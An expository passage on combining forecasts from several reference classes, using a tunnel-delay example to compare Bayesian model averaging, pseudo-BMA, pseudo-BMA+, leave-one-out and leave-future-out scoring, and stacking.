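The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With a true rate of 20 percent, it is 0.044 for class A and 0.092 for class B, so class A gains an average of about 0.047 log points on class B with every tunnel.

The log of the odds between the two classes is the log of the prior odds plus the difference between their total log scores. By the law of large numbers, the average difference per case settles down to the difference between the divergences. After n cases, therefore,

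ln(weight on A / weight on B) ≈ ln(prior odds) + n × [D(p, q_B) − D(p, q_A)].

Unless the bracket is exactly zero, the last term grows without limit and the odds grow exponentially, here by a factor of about 111 with every 100 tunnels. The prior odds add only a constant to the log odds. A planner who initially thought class B four times as likely as class A would reach the same weights about 30 tunnels later. With more than two classes, the argument applies to each pair, so all the weight eventually goes to the class with the smallest divergence.

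More data generally does not remove the effect of using the wrong model, according to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026).

Even the class closest to the truth can be far from it. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) warns that predictions made with Bayesian weights can then be arbitrarily poor compared with those from other weights. Suppose two classes give rates of 1 and 99 percent, and the true rate is 40 percent. The Bayesian weight eventually concentrates on the first class, whose forecast of 1 percent has an expected log score of −1.85. Equal weights would give a forecast of 50 percent and a score of −0.69.

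The closest class is the one with the smallest divergence, which is not always the closest in percentage points. Classes A and B have equal divergences when the true rate is about 22.6 percent, rather than at their midpoint of 25 percent. If the true rate is 22 percent, the weight eventually goes to class A and the forecast approaches 10 percent. If the true rate is 23 percent, the weight goes to class B and the forecast approaches 40 percent, so a one-point change in the true rate moves the long-run forecast by 30 points.

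When two reference classes are almost equally wrong, chance determines which one gets more weight. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that even when two candidates are equally wrong, the posterior may put most of its weight on one of them. In the tunnel example with a true rate of 22.6 percent, the probability that one class gets more than 99 percent of the weight is a little over one half with 100 tunnels and about 85 percent with 1,000. Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from long genetic sequences face a version of this problem. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, when the candidate trees are almost equally wrong, confidence grows faster than accuracy as data accumulate.

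The winner can also change when the true rate is some way from the tie. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2023), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, stress that redrawing the data may give nearly all the weight to a different model. With a true rate of 20 percent, about one in eight records of 100 tunnels would contain at least 25 late ones, which would give class B at least 98.6 percent of the weight and a forecast of just under 40 percent. Over half would contain 20 or fewer, which would give class A at least 99 percent of the weight. So most planners would be very confident in one class, but they would disagree about which.

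BMA is guaranteed to favor the closest candidate only in the long run. Grünwald and de Heide, in a comment published with the 2018 paper, describe data in which half the points sit exactly at zero and the rest scatter around a flat line. The flat line is the closest of a series of increasingly wiggly curves, but it wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. BMA put nearly all its weight on the wiggliest curves until there were about twice as many observations as curves. A wiggly model could score well by averaging over many curves that were each far from the truth. Classes with fixed rates can't do this because they have nothing to average, but a class model that estimates many rates at once might.

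When the record is short, the weights may stay spread across several classes. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that the best model's posterior probability is often well below 1, as class A's was with 20 tunnels. Averaging can then be better than choosing one model. Yao and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on 15 variables and gave each of 15 candidate models only one of them. BMA predicted better than choosing a single model, but this advantage disappears as the sample grows because BMA also ends up choosing a single model.

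### Eight candidates and no true one

A simpler simulation in the same paper shows the convergence for measurements instead of yes-or-no outcomes. Yao and colleagues drew observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. Their eight candidates had the same standard deviation, whole-number means from 1 to 8, and no parameters to estimate. Each had a prior probability of one eighth.

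For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is half the squared distance between the means, so it is 0.08 for the candidate centred on 3 and 0.18 for the one centred on 4. If the sample mean is exactly 3.4, the odds of 3 against 4 after n observations are e^(n/10), which is about 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations, 150 to 1 after 50 and nearly 500 million to 1 after 200.

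The simulation compared the methods at sample sizes from 3 to 200, with 500 repetitions and 200 fresh test points. As the samples grew, BMA converged on the curve centred on 3 and stayed 0.4 too low, while stacking kept a mixture and scored better at all but the smallest sizes. No weighting could have been perfect, because mixing the curves centred on 3 and 4 can give the right mean, but the mixture is wider than the true distribution.

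Yao and colleagues then kept the sample at 15 observations and added copies of the candidate centred on 4. Each copy gets its own share of the prior, so going from one such candidate to two doubles the weight on 4 relative to 3. BMA's predictions got worse with more copies. For a sample mean of 3.4, the total weight on 4 is 18 percent with one candidate centred there, 53 percent with five and 69 percent with ten.

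Forecasters can easily enter the same class twice by accident. "Metro tunnels", "urban rail tunnels" and "underground railways since 1990" may have nearly the same members and the same rate of 40 percent. If the planners with 20 tunnels enter class B under all three names, class A's weight falls from 72 to 46 percent and the forecast rises from 18 to 26 percent, without any new evidence. They could avoid this by splitting one class's prior weight among the three names, which statisticians call a dilution prior, but they would first have to notice that the classes are near-duplicates.

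In another comment on the paper, the statistician Merlise Clyde kept the same eight candidates but moved the true mean from 3.4 to 42. BMA then converges on 8, and stacking can do no better. Likewise, if two reference classes gave base rates of 5 and 10 percent and the truth was 20, no mixture could improve on giving all the weight to the 10 percent class. Convergence to one class is harmful when the classes err in different directions, or on different cases, so that each could correct the other.

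### Choosing a model and combining models

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argues that people fault BMA for doing badly at combining models, which it was not designed to do. Pedro Domingos had compared several ways of combining classifiers on benchmark data, found that BMA did worst and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka replied that BMA is a form of "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight across several only because the data are too limited to identify which one.

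The difference shows in the probability that each approach gives to a whole record. For BMA it is

Σₖ P(Mₖ) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | Mₖ),

while for a fixed mixture of the classes it is

Πᵢ Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | Mₖ).

In the first formula, a single coin toss picks the class that governs every tunnel, while in the second each tunnel gets its own toss. If the coin is fair, the record of 100 tunnels is about 83 times as probable under the second formula as under the first. Reichelt and colleagues similarly explain that a Bayesian weight is the probability that a model generated the data, whereas a mixture weight estimates the probability that a new observation comes from that model.

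Minka's illustration uses three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the category "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a hypothesis about where the "o" points are. A majority vote among the three circles classifies every point correctly. BMA starts with roughly equal weights and then shifts toward the topmost circle, which fits slightly better because the placement isn't quite symmetric. Its accuracy on test points therefore falls as the training data increase. The weight shifts more slowly when the hypotheses are closer in accuracy, but Minka notes that even with error rates of 20 and 19.99 percent, it all eventually goes to the hypothesis with the lower rate.

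Bayes' rule can still handle combinations if the forecaster treats the combinations as the hypotheses. In the tunnel example, the planners would treat the weight on class A as an unknown number between 0 and 1. A uniform prior on that weight is the same as a uniform prior on late rates between 10 and 40 percent. After 20 late tunnels in 100, the forecast is about 20.6 percent, and with more data it would approach the true rate. The only change from before is that the planners no longer assume that one class is right.

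### Do the weights need a true model?

In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) reject the idea that Bayesian weights make sense only in M-closed problems. They argue that Bayes' rule compares candidates with one another, not with the truth. On this view, a weight of 99.1 percent means that class A is about 111 times as plausible as class B, though both may be wrong. A prior probability always depends on background knowledge, which narrows the endless conceivable candidates to a few worth comparing.

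They also argue that the objection would rule out ordinary estimation. Suppose a transplanted tumour grows in a mouse with probability (1/2)ᵏ, where k is the number of genes involved and is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If one of six transplants succeeds, Bayes' rule makes k = 3 the most probable value, at 27 percent, and gives the next transplant a 14 percent chance of success. These numbers are the same whether a statistician treats k as an unknown quantity in one model or treats its ten values as ten models. Anyone who objects to averaging over the ten models because none may be true should therefore also object to estimating k.

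The mathematics is right. A statistician who estimated how often tunnels finish late but allowed only the values 10 and 40 percent would also converge on 10 percent. Most people who estimate a rate allow everything from 0 to 1, so some permitted value is always close to the truth. Two reference classes leave a gap of thirty points with the truth somewhere inside it. Reichelt and colleagues similarly describe averaging over a finite set of models as especially vulnerable to misspecification. So the objection applies to estimation, but it matters much less when the permitted values lie close together.

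Reading the weights as relative plausibility doesn't justify the forecast either. The planners can accept that class A is 111 times as plausible as class B, but to get 10.3 percent they have to average the classes' forecasts as if the two classes covered every possibility. That figure is correct for someone who knows that the true rate is either 10 or 40 percent. The planners don't know that, and after 100 tunnels they have good reason to think it false. Including the assumption in the background knowledge makes it explicit but doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

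A better response, which Gronau and Wagenmakers recommend, is to improve the list of models when even the best one describes the data poorly. The planners could bring back class C, which has an unknown rate and a uniform prior. With equal priors on the three classes and 20 late tunnels in 100, class C gets 89 percent of the weight, class A gets 11 percent and class B gets about 0.1 percent. The forecast is 19.5 percent. Yao and colleagues also prefer a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases, if somebody can build it. In another comment on their paper, McAlinn, Aastveit and West report that BMA often converges quickly on the wrong model in economic forecasting, but they blame people who apply the rules without checking the assumptions.

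Expanding the list is easy when the only unknown is a single rate, but harder when one class sorts tunnels by cost, another by purpose and a third by country. A model with all three would need a rate for every combination, and most combinations would have few or no past cases. This is the same problem Venn had with the consumptive Englishmen, and it is why forecasters wanted to weight the classes.

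The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gronau and Wagenmakers want to know which psychological theory the data support, and a ratio of 111 to 1 may be what they need for that. They accept that stacking "may be a valuable tool in case prediction is the main goal". For someone who only wants a forecast, their defence works if the list of reference classes can be expanded to include something close to the truth. If the list is fixed and short, their defence does not improve the forecast of 10.3 percent.

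### Signs that the weights have failed

A forecaster never sees the true rate, but the record often contains signs that no reference class is right. In the example with 100 tunnels, the planners could look for the following signs.

- The leading class fits badly on its own. If the true rate were 10 percent, a record of 100 tunnels would contain 20 or more late ones only about once in 500 times. Bayesian weights cannot reveal this, because they depend only on how the classes compare with each other.
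- A plain average beats the leader. An equal mixture of the two classes has a total log score of −50.7 on the record, against −54.5 for class A and −59.2 for class B. If one class were right, an equal mixture would seldom outscore it by nearly four points.
- The weights are lopsided although the classes score about the same per case. Class A averages −0.54 and class B averages −0.59. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents this pattern in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience. It also occurs when the leading class is right, so it is a reason to check the fit and proves nothing alone.
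- Adding cases moves the forecast away from the observed frequency. Between 20 and 100 tunnels, the late share stayed at 20 percent while the forecast fell from 18 to 10.
- Different parts of the record favour different classes. Suppose 8 of the late tunnels are among the first 50 and 12 are among the last 50, an ordinary split. The first half alone gives class A 99.7 percent of the weight, and the second half alone gives class B 77 percent.

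## Leave-one-out scores and pseudo-BMA weights

Bayesian weights went wrong in two ways in the tunnel example. Halving the range of class C's prior doubled its marginal likelihood, although its forecast hardly changed. A longer record moved nearly all the weight onto class A, which was wrong. Scoring the classes by leave-one-out prediction largely fixes the first problem but helps much less with the second.

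### Predicting each case from all the others

Take the city's record of 20 tunnels, of which 4 opened at least two years late. To compute a leave-one-out (LOO) score, the planners set one tunnel aside, let the class learn from the other 19, and note the log score of its forecast for the missing tunnel. They do this for every tunnel and add up the scores:

LOOₖ = Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ),

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the outcomes except the i-th.

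Class C has an unknown rate and a uniform prior. If the tunnel left out was late, 3 of the other 19 were late, so the predicted probability of lateness is (1 + 3)/(2 + 19), or 4/21. If it was on time, 15 of the other 19 were on time, so the predicted probability of being on time is (1 + 15)/(2 + 19), or 16/21. The LOO score is therefore 4 ln(4/21) + 16 ln(16/21), or −10.98.

The log marginal likelihood of the same class on the same record is −11.53. Both numbers are sums of 20 log scores, but every forecast in the LOO score uses the other 19 tunnels, while only the last forecast in the marginal likelihood does.

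Fong and Holmes show exactly how the log marginal likelihood relates to the LOO score. In their procedure, the model predicts each of p left-out cases from the rest, and the log scores are averaged over every possible choice of p cases. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages for p = 1, 2, …, n, while the LOO score is n times the first of them. For class C, the average score is −0.549 when it learns from 19 tunnels, −0.609 from two, −0.639 from one and −0.693 from none. Forecasts based on two tunnels or fewer account for more than half of the gap between the LOO score of −10.98 and the log marginal likelihood of −11.53. Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, expresses the same relation as an average of the LOO scores of every subset of the data, including single-case subsets, which the model predicts from its prior alone.

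The planners will forecast the new tunnel from 20 outcomes, so a score for predictions made from 19 is close to what they want to know. How well class C would have predicted with no data mostly reflects the choice of prior. However, LOO barely rewards a planner for correctly ruling out rates above one half in advance. Narrowing class C's prior in this way raises the exponential of its LOO score by only 3 percent.

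Exact LOO requires fitting the model once for every case left out, and a complicated model can take hours to fit even once. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling avoids this by fitting the model once to all the data and reweighting the result to approximate leaving out each case. Class models like these don't need it, because a one-line formula gives their LOO forecasts.

### From LOO scores to weights

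Pseudo-BMA puts the LOO score where BMA has the log marginal likelihood:

wₖ = exp(LOOₖ) / Σⱼ exp(LOOⱼ).

The formula has no priors on the classes, so it corresponds to BMA with equal priors. With the three classes and 20 tunnels, the weights are as follows.

| | Class A (10%) | Class B (40%) | Class C (unknown rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| BMA, class C's prior limited to 0–0.5 | 41% | 16% | 43% |
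| Pseudo-BMA | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Pseudo-BMA, class C's prior limited to 0–0.5 | 43% | 17% | 40% |

Yao and colleagues trace the method to two sources. In 1978 Hirotugu Akaike suggested weights proportional to exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is the Akaike Information Criterion. In 1979 Seymour Geisser and William Eddy proposed "pseudo Bayes factors", which compare two models by the products of their LOO probabilities. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, LOO and AIC agree in large samples. The name pseudo-BMA is more recent. Vehtari recalls in *Stacking, pseudo-BMA, and AIC type weights for combining Bayesian predictive distributions* that users of the statistical software Stan had been suggesting weights of this kind, and that doubts about the practice prompted the research.

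Class C shows where Akaike's penalty of one point per fitted number comes from. A class with its rate fixed at exactly 20 percent would score −10.01 on the 20 tunnels. Class C scores 0.98 less because its rate is estimated each time without the tunnel being predicted. For a record of n tunnels with a late share of exactly 20 percent, the gap is n ln((n + 1)/n), which approaches 1 as n grows.

Gronau and Wagenmakers have objected to this behaviour. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and the record always matches it. In their view, a good method should become certain that the fixed class is right. BMA does so slowly, giving the fixed class 91 percent of the weight against class C after 100 tunnels and 99 percent after 10,000. Pseudo-BMA never gives it more than e/(1 + e), or about 73 percent, because the gap in scores never exceeds one point. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Berger (2005), in *Some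 Bayesian predictive approaches to model selection*, likewise show that many pseudo-Bayes factors behave differently from ordinary ones in large samples.

In reply, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”* that the two models end up making the same predictions. After 100 tunnels, class C's forecast is 20.6 percent, so it makes little difference how the weight is split. This seems a good answer for the planners, who want a forecast, but it is less satisfying for a scientist who wants to know whether a rate is exactly 20 percent.

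BMA can also do badly when the true model is among the candidates. In a second version of the 15-variable simulation by Yao and colleagues, the candidate models used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15. With large samples, pseudo-BMA put nearly all its weight on the true model, which used all 15 variables. The priors on the coefficients kept BMA from doing the same.

### Fixed rates and the return of concentration

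Classes A and B have fixed rates, so leaving out a tunnel doesn't change their predictions. Class A, for example, gives every tunnel a 10 percent chance of being late, and its LOO score and log marginal likelihood are both −10.9. For fixed-rate classes, pseudo-BMA is therefore the same as BMA with equal priors. On the record of 100 tunnels, pseudo-BMA gives class A 99.1 percent of the weight and forecasts a 10.3 percent chance that a tunnel will be late, as before.

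Estimating each class's rate from the record would help keep the weights from concentrating on one class only if the classes' forecasts moved closer together as the record grew. Otherwise the gap between their LOO totals keeps growing, and the weights concentrate as they do under BMA.

Like BMA, pseudo-BMA can give distorted weights when some of the models are near-duplicates. A tutorial for Stan fits four models of the energy content of primate milk to data on 17 species. The best model gets 96 percent of the weight under Akaike-type weights, which are close to pseudo-BMA. Entering one of the poor models ten times instead of once cuts the best model's weight to 85 percent.

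### Pseudo-BMA+ and the Bayesian bootstrap

Using the LOO score alone assumes that the record shows exactly what future tunnels will be like. But the record has 20 late tunnels in 100 and could easily have had 16 or 25, and with 25 the weights would have favored class B. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend pseudo-BMA+, which averages the weights over many plausible versions of the record.

It creates these versions with the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. The ordinary bootstrap draws 100 tunnels from the record at random, with replacement, so some tunnels count two or three times and others not at all. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026) list these discrete weights among the limitations of the ordinary bootstrap. The Bayesian bootstrap instead gives every tunnel a random fractional weight. One way to generate the weights is to cut a stick at 99 random points and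 use the lengths of the 100 pieces. These weights follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

The planners compute pseudo-BMA+ weights as follows.

1. For every tunnel i and class k, record the LOO log score zᵢₖ.
2. Draw random weights α₁, …, αₙ that sum to one, and use the same weights for all the classes.
3. Compute each class's reweighted total, n Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢₖ.
4. Exponentiate the totals and rescale them to sum to one, as in pseudo-BMA.
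5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and average the results.

With two fixed-rate classes, the only thing that matters in each draw is the combined weight of the 20 late tunnels, which can be called s. The odds in favour of class A are then

1.5^(100(1 − s)) / 4^(100s).

If s is 0.20, the odds in favor of class A are again 111 to 1. If s is 0.22, class A's weight is 76 percent, and if s is 0.25, it is 1.4 percent. Across draws, s follows a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 80, and 95 percent of its values lie between about 0.13 and 0.28. Averaging class A's weight over that distribution gives 74.7 percent, which makes the combined forecast 17.6 percent. If the true rate is 20 percent, the expected log score improves from −0.542 to −0.502, close to the best possible −0.500.

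A normal approximation to the difference in total scores gives about 74 percent, so it would have been adequate here. Yao and colleagues prefer the bootstrap because individual scores are often highly skewed, as Class A's are, with 80 scores of −0.11 and 20 of −2.30.

Yao and colleagues state in their 2017 preprint, and again in the version published in 2018, that pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+ give the same weights as BMA in the example with eight normal curves because the candidates have no parameters to estimate. This is right about pseudo-BMA but wrong about pseudo-BMA+. Classes A and B have no parameters either, yet pseudo-BMA gives class A 99.1 percent of the weight and pseudo-BMA+ gives it 74.7 percent. Vehtari and colleagues note that the two methods do coincide if each model's LOO probability is the same for every case. Reweighting the cases then has no effect. Class A doesn't meet this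 condition, because it gives a probability of 0.9 to what happened in some tunnels and 0.1 in others.

In practice, the bootstrap makes the weights less extreme. In the primate milk example, the best model's weight falls from 96 to 86 percent. In Yao and colleagues' simulation with one variable per candidate, pseudo-BMA+ consistently predicted better than pseudo-BMA.

The caution wears off as the record grows. The next table keeps the late share at 20 percent.

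| Tunnels in the record | Weight on class A, BMA | Weight on class A, pseudo-BMA+ | Forecast, pseudo-BMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72.0% | 62.9% | 21.1% |
| 100 | 99.1% | 74.7% | 17.6% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 97.9% | 10.6% |

The reason is that most single draws give one class much more weight than the other. Class A gets more than half the weight whenever s is below 22.6 percent, the rate at which the two classes are equally wrong, and with 100 tunnels this happens in about 75 percent of draws. So the pseudo-BMA+ weight is roughly the probability that class A is the better of the two. As the record grows, that probability approaches 100 percent, and so does the weight. But even if class A is certainly better than class B, a mixture of the two may forecast better than class A alone. Pseudo-BMA+ delays the concentration of weight on one class, which may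 be enough for records of a few hundred cases, but it never scores the mixture.

The Bayesian bootstrap makes its own assumptions, which Rubin called "somewhat peculiar". It gives zero probability to any value absent from the record, so if no recorded tunnel had been late, no reweighting would include a late one.

### Which cases to leave out

LOO uses each recorded case as a stand-in for the next one. This is reasonable if the cases are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. Aki Vehtari (2018), in *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid*, stresses that exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the late rate is unknown, one late tunnel raises the probability that the next will be late, so the tunnels aren't independent, but they can still be exchangeable.

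Exchangeability depends on what the forecaster knows. Two tunnels may be exchangeable if the forecaster knows only that both carry metros, but not once the forecaster learns that one runs under a river. *Cross-validation FAQ* applies the idea to opinion polls. To test whether a model would work in a new American state, a forecaster can leave out all the data from one state and predict it from the others. This makes sense if the states are exchangeable given the information available.

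The same reasoning applies to the 100 tunnels from several cities. If the new tunnel is in a city that already has tunnels in the record, leaving out one tunnel at a time imitates the prediction the planners need to make. If it is in a new city, they should leave out a whole city at a time, because tunnels in the same city share soil, contractors and politics. They should also apply the bootstrap weights to whole cities, since reweighting single tunnels would overstate how much information the record contains.

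A more common problem is that LOO uses later cases to forecast earlier ones. Suppose that the first 10 of the 20 tunnels all opened on time and that the 4 late ones are among the last 10. Under LOO, class C's forecast for the eleventh tunnel uses the outcomes of the twelfth to the twentieth, which the planners could not have known at the time. Class C's LOO scores on the last 10 tunnels add up to −8.26. If each forecast uses only earlier tunnels, the total is −9.13. Had the late tunnels been evenly split between the two halves, the totals would have been −5.49 and −5.33, and using LOO would have done no harm.

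Forecasting later cases from earlier ones is called leave-future-out scoring. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, choose a minimum number of cases L from which a model can learn and then add up the log scores of the later forecasts:

LFO = Σ ln P(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ, M), for i = L, …, n − 1.

When L is zero, this is the log marginal likelihood.

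Bürkner and colleagues tested both scores on Lake Huron's annual water levels from 1875 to 1972. Their model predicted each level from the previous four and was fitted to at least 20 years of data. Its leave-future-out score was −93.5, while its LOO score was −88.9, too optimistic by more than four points. In their simulations, LOO overestimated how well models would predict the next observation whenever the series had a trend or each value depended on earlier ones, and trends made the error worse.

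Leave-one-out scoring can suit dated records when the question is about a past period. Vehtari gives the example of a researcher asking whether more babies were born on certain special days in some past period. Leaving out single days suits that question because each missing day lies inside the period. The planners' new tunnel comes after every tunnel on file, so they should use leave-future-out scoring, which predicts later cases from earlier ones, at least if the late rate may be changing.

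For classes A and B the scores would be the same either way, since neither class's base rate is updated from the record. But the base rates have to come from projects that finished before the tunnels being scored. For a tunnel begun in 1995, a rate of 10 percent computed from projects completed by 2020 would use later outcomes. If tunnels take ten years to build, a fair test uses only the outcomes that people knew ten years before each opening.

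The planners can use leave-future-out scores instead of LOO scores in the pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+ formulas, but this leaves fewer scored cases. With L set to 10, only half of the 20 tunnels are scored. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, note that both generic and time-ordered schemes are valid for dependent data in large samples, but that sampling variability affects their accuracy in small ones. LOO may therefore be the better choice for a short record when nothing suggests that the rate has changed.

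## Choosing the best-predicting mixture by stacking

Pseudo-BMA+ scores each class separately and turns the scores into weights, although the planners will use those weights to make a mixture. Stacking scores the mixtures themselves and chooses the weights whose mixture has the best LOO score on the record.

### From guesses to probabilities

Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* introduced stacking in 1992 for algorithms that learn from examples, such as programs that learn to pronounce English text. People who had several algorithms usually compared them by cross-validation and kept only the one with the smallest error, a strategy Wolpert called "winner-takes-all". But cross-validation also produces a list of every algorithm's guesses for examples it had not seen, alongside the right answers. Wolpert used this list to train a second algorithm to work out the right answer from the guesses.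 Winner-takes-all is a crude version of this method, in which the second algorithm always uses the guess of the algorithm with the smallest error.

Wolpert had no firm rules for choosing the second algorithm and called this part of the method "black art". Ting and Witten still used the phrase seven years later in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (1999). In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman studied a simple version for predicting quantities, in which the second step is a weighted average of the guesses. The weights minimise the squared leave-one-out error, subject to none of them being negative.

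Smyth and Wolpert (1998) then applied stacking to probability forecasts in *An Evaluation of Linearly Combining Density Estimators via Stacking*, choosing weights by the log score of the mixture. On real and artificial data, their mixtures predicted new cases better than equally weighted mixtures did. They also predicted better than the best single model, even when the researchers used the test data to pick that model.

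Economists developed the same method independently. Stephen Hall and James Mitchell proposed it in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano worked out many of its properties in *Optimal Prediction Pools* (working paper 2009, journal article 2011). Yao and colleagues then extended stacking to Bayesian models in general by using the models' LOO forecasts. Their version works with any scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but they recommend the log score.

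### The objective and how to solve it

With the log score, the stacking weights are the solution to this problem:

maximise Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ], subject to wₖ ≥ 0 for every k and Σₖ wₖ = 1.

The inner sum is the probability that the mixture gave to the outcome of case i, and the outer sum adds up the log scores. Pseudo-BMA takes the logarithm for each class first, so it doesn't take into account what the mixture would have predicted.

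The constraints guarantee that every forecast is a probability. Suppose only 5 percent of the tunnels on record had opened late. Without the constraints, the best weights on the 10 percent and 40 percent classes would be 7/6 and −1/6, which give exactly 5 percent. But if a later tunnel's chances of opening late were 10 percent according to the first class and 80 percent according to the second, the same weights would forecast −1.7 percent.

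For dated records, forecasts made from earlier cases can replace the LOO forecasts. Presicce and Banerjee (2026) do this with satellite data in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*. They choose the weights by how well the mixture predicted each observation from the ones before it.

No general formula gives the best weights, but they are easy to find numerically. The log score is a concave function of the weights, so it has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. Geweke and Amisano found the best weights for six models over 7,324 days of share prices in 0.22 seconds. With two classes, a planner can try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 in a spreadsheet. For more classes, Smyth and Wolpert use the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which takes four steps for this problem.

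1. Give every class the same weight.
2. For each case, multiply each class's weight by the probability the class gave to the outcome, and rescale the products to sum to one.
3. Average the results over all the cases. These averages are the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule applied to one case at a time. BMA applies it to the whole record at once.

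To check the weights, we divide the probability a class gave to each outcome by the probability the mixture gave it, and average these ratios over the record. At the best weights, this average is exactly 1 for every class with a positive weight and at most 1 for every class with a weight of zero. If a class has an average above 1, giving it more weight would improve the mixture.

### Two classes with constant rates

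Class A gives every tunnel a 10 percent chance of opening at least two years late, and class B gives every tunnel a 40 percent chance. If w is the weight on class A, the mixture gives every tunnel a chance of 0.4 − 0.3w. If 20 percent of the tunnels on record opened that late, the constant forecast with the best log score is 20 percent, so w is 2/3 and the weight on class B is 1/3.

If the share of late tunnels stays the same, the length of the record does not change the stacking weights. They are 2/3 and 1/3 whether 4 tunnels in 20 were late, 20 in 100 or 2,000 in 10,000. The forecasts of BMA and pseudo-BMA+ move towards 10 percent as the record grows.

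Stacking is also less sensitive to chance variation. In the record with 8 late tunnels among the first 50 and 12 among the last 50, BMA would forecast 10 percent from the first half alone and 33 percent from the second half alone, while stacking would forecast 16 and 24 percent.

But these forecasts are just the shares of late tunnels in each half, which the planners could have counted without looking up a base rate for large transport projects or metro tunnels. When each class gives one constant rate, the classes only set a lower and an upper limit on the forecast. If 5 percent of the tunnels on record had been late, or none, stacking would give all the weight to class A, which has the lower rate, and the forecast would be 10 percent. If half had been late, class B would get all the weight and the forecast would be 40 percent.

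So stacking constant rates is a roundabout way of using the record itself as the reference class. Stacking gives the planners something new only when the classes give different forecasts for different cases. In the record with ten metro tunnels and ten water tunnels, where all four late ones carried metros, the fuller version of class B gave metro tunnels a 40 percent chance of being late and water tunnels 5 percent. Stacking gives that version all the weight, so its forecast for a new metro tunnel is 40 percent, twice the overall frequency.

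### Classes that differ by case

Suppose two classes have each forecast the same ten cases. In six of them, class A gave a probability of 0.8 to what happened and class B gave 0.4. In the other four, class A gave 0.3 and class B gave 0.7.

With a weight of w on class A, the mixture gave the outcome a probability of 0.4 + 0.4w in each of the six cases and 0.7 − 0.4w in each of the four. Its total log score is

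6 ln(0.4 + 0.4w) + 4 ln(0.7 − 0.4w).

The slope of this function is 2.4/(0.4 + 0.4w) − 1.6/(0.7 − 0.4w), which is zero when w is 0.65.

| | Class A | Class B | Mixture, 65% on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the outcome, six cases | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the outcome, four cases | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Total log score | −6.15 | −6.92 | −5.78 |

The four-step procedure gives the same answer. Starting from equal weights, class A's share is 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent, in each of the six cases and 0.15/0.5, or 30 percent, in each of the four. The average across all ten cases, 52 percent, becomes the new weight. The weight is 61 percent after 10 rounds and 65 percent, to the nearest point, after 30.

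The mixture does better than class A because the log score penalizes low probabilities severely. In the six cases, mixing in some of class B lowers the probability of the outcome from 0.80 to 0.66 and the score by 0.19 points a case. In the other four, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.44 and the score by 0.38 points a case. The comparison somewhat favors the mixture because the same ten cases determined its weights. Weights from so few cases are also unstable.

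BMA gives class A 68 percent of the weight here, so the two methods nearly agree so far. They diverge if the same pattern continues. The next table repeats the ten cases ten times.

| Weight on class A | 10 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 68% | 99.95% |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 61% | 84% |
| Stacking | 65% | 65% |

On the 100 cases, the stacked mixture scores −57.8 and BMA's mixture scores −61.5, about the same as class A alone. If class A gives a new case a 30 percent chance and class B gives it 60 percent, stacking forecasts 40.5 percent and BMA forecasts 30 percent. BMA no longer uses class B, even though class B is right in four cases out of ten.

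Replacing the log score with the Brier score would lower the stacking weight only from 65 to 60 percent, because the Brier score penalizes a forecast less for giving a low probability to the outcome that occurred.

A class can predict much worse than another and still improve the mixture. Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, give an example with two fixed forecasting models. The better one predicts well most of the time but gives a probability of less than 0.1 percent to a range of outcomes that occur about 5 percent of the time. The other puts a quarter of its probability on outcomes that almost never happen, but it covers the range that the first one misses. After 100 observations, BMA typically gives the second model a weight of about 2 in 10¹⁷, while the best mixture gives it 9.2 percent. Including it at that weight raises the expected log score over 100 observations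 from −269.1 to −230.3, compared with −225.3 for the true distribution.

Smyth and Wolpert argue that stacking generally works best when the models capture different aspects of the data, so that their errors do not coincide. Three reference classes all based on project size will probably gain less from stacking than one based on size, one on purpose and one on country.

### Tests on simulated and real data

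Yao and colleagues tested stacking in both of their 15-variable simulations. All 15 variables had an effect, though none had a very strong one. Together they explained 80 percent of the variation in the outcome, and the rest was random noise. Sample sizes ranged from 5 to 200. For each size, they repeated the simulation 100 times and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations.

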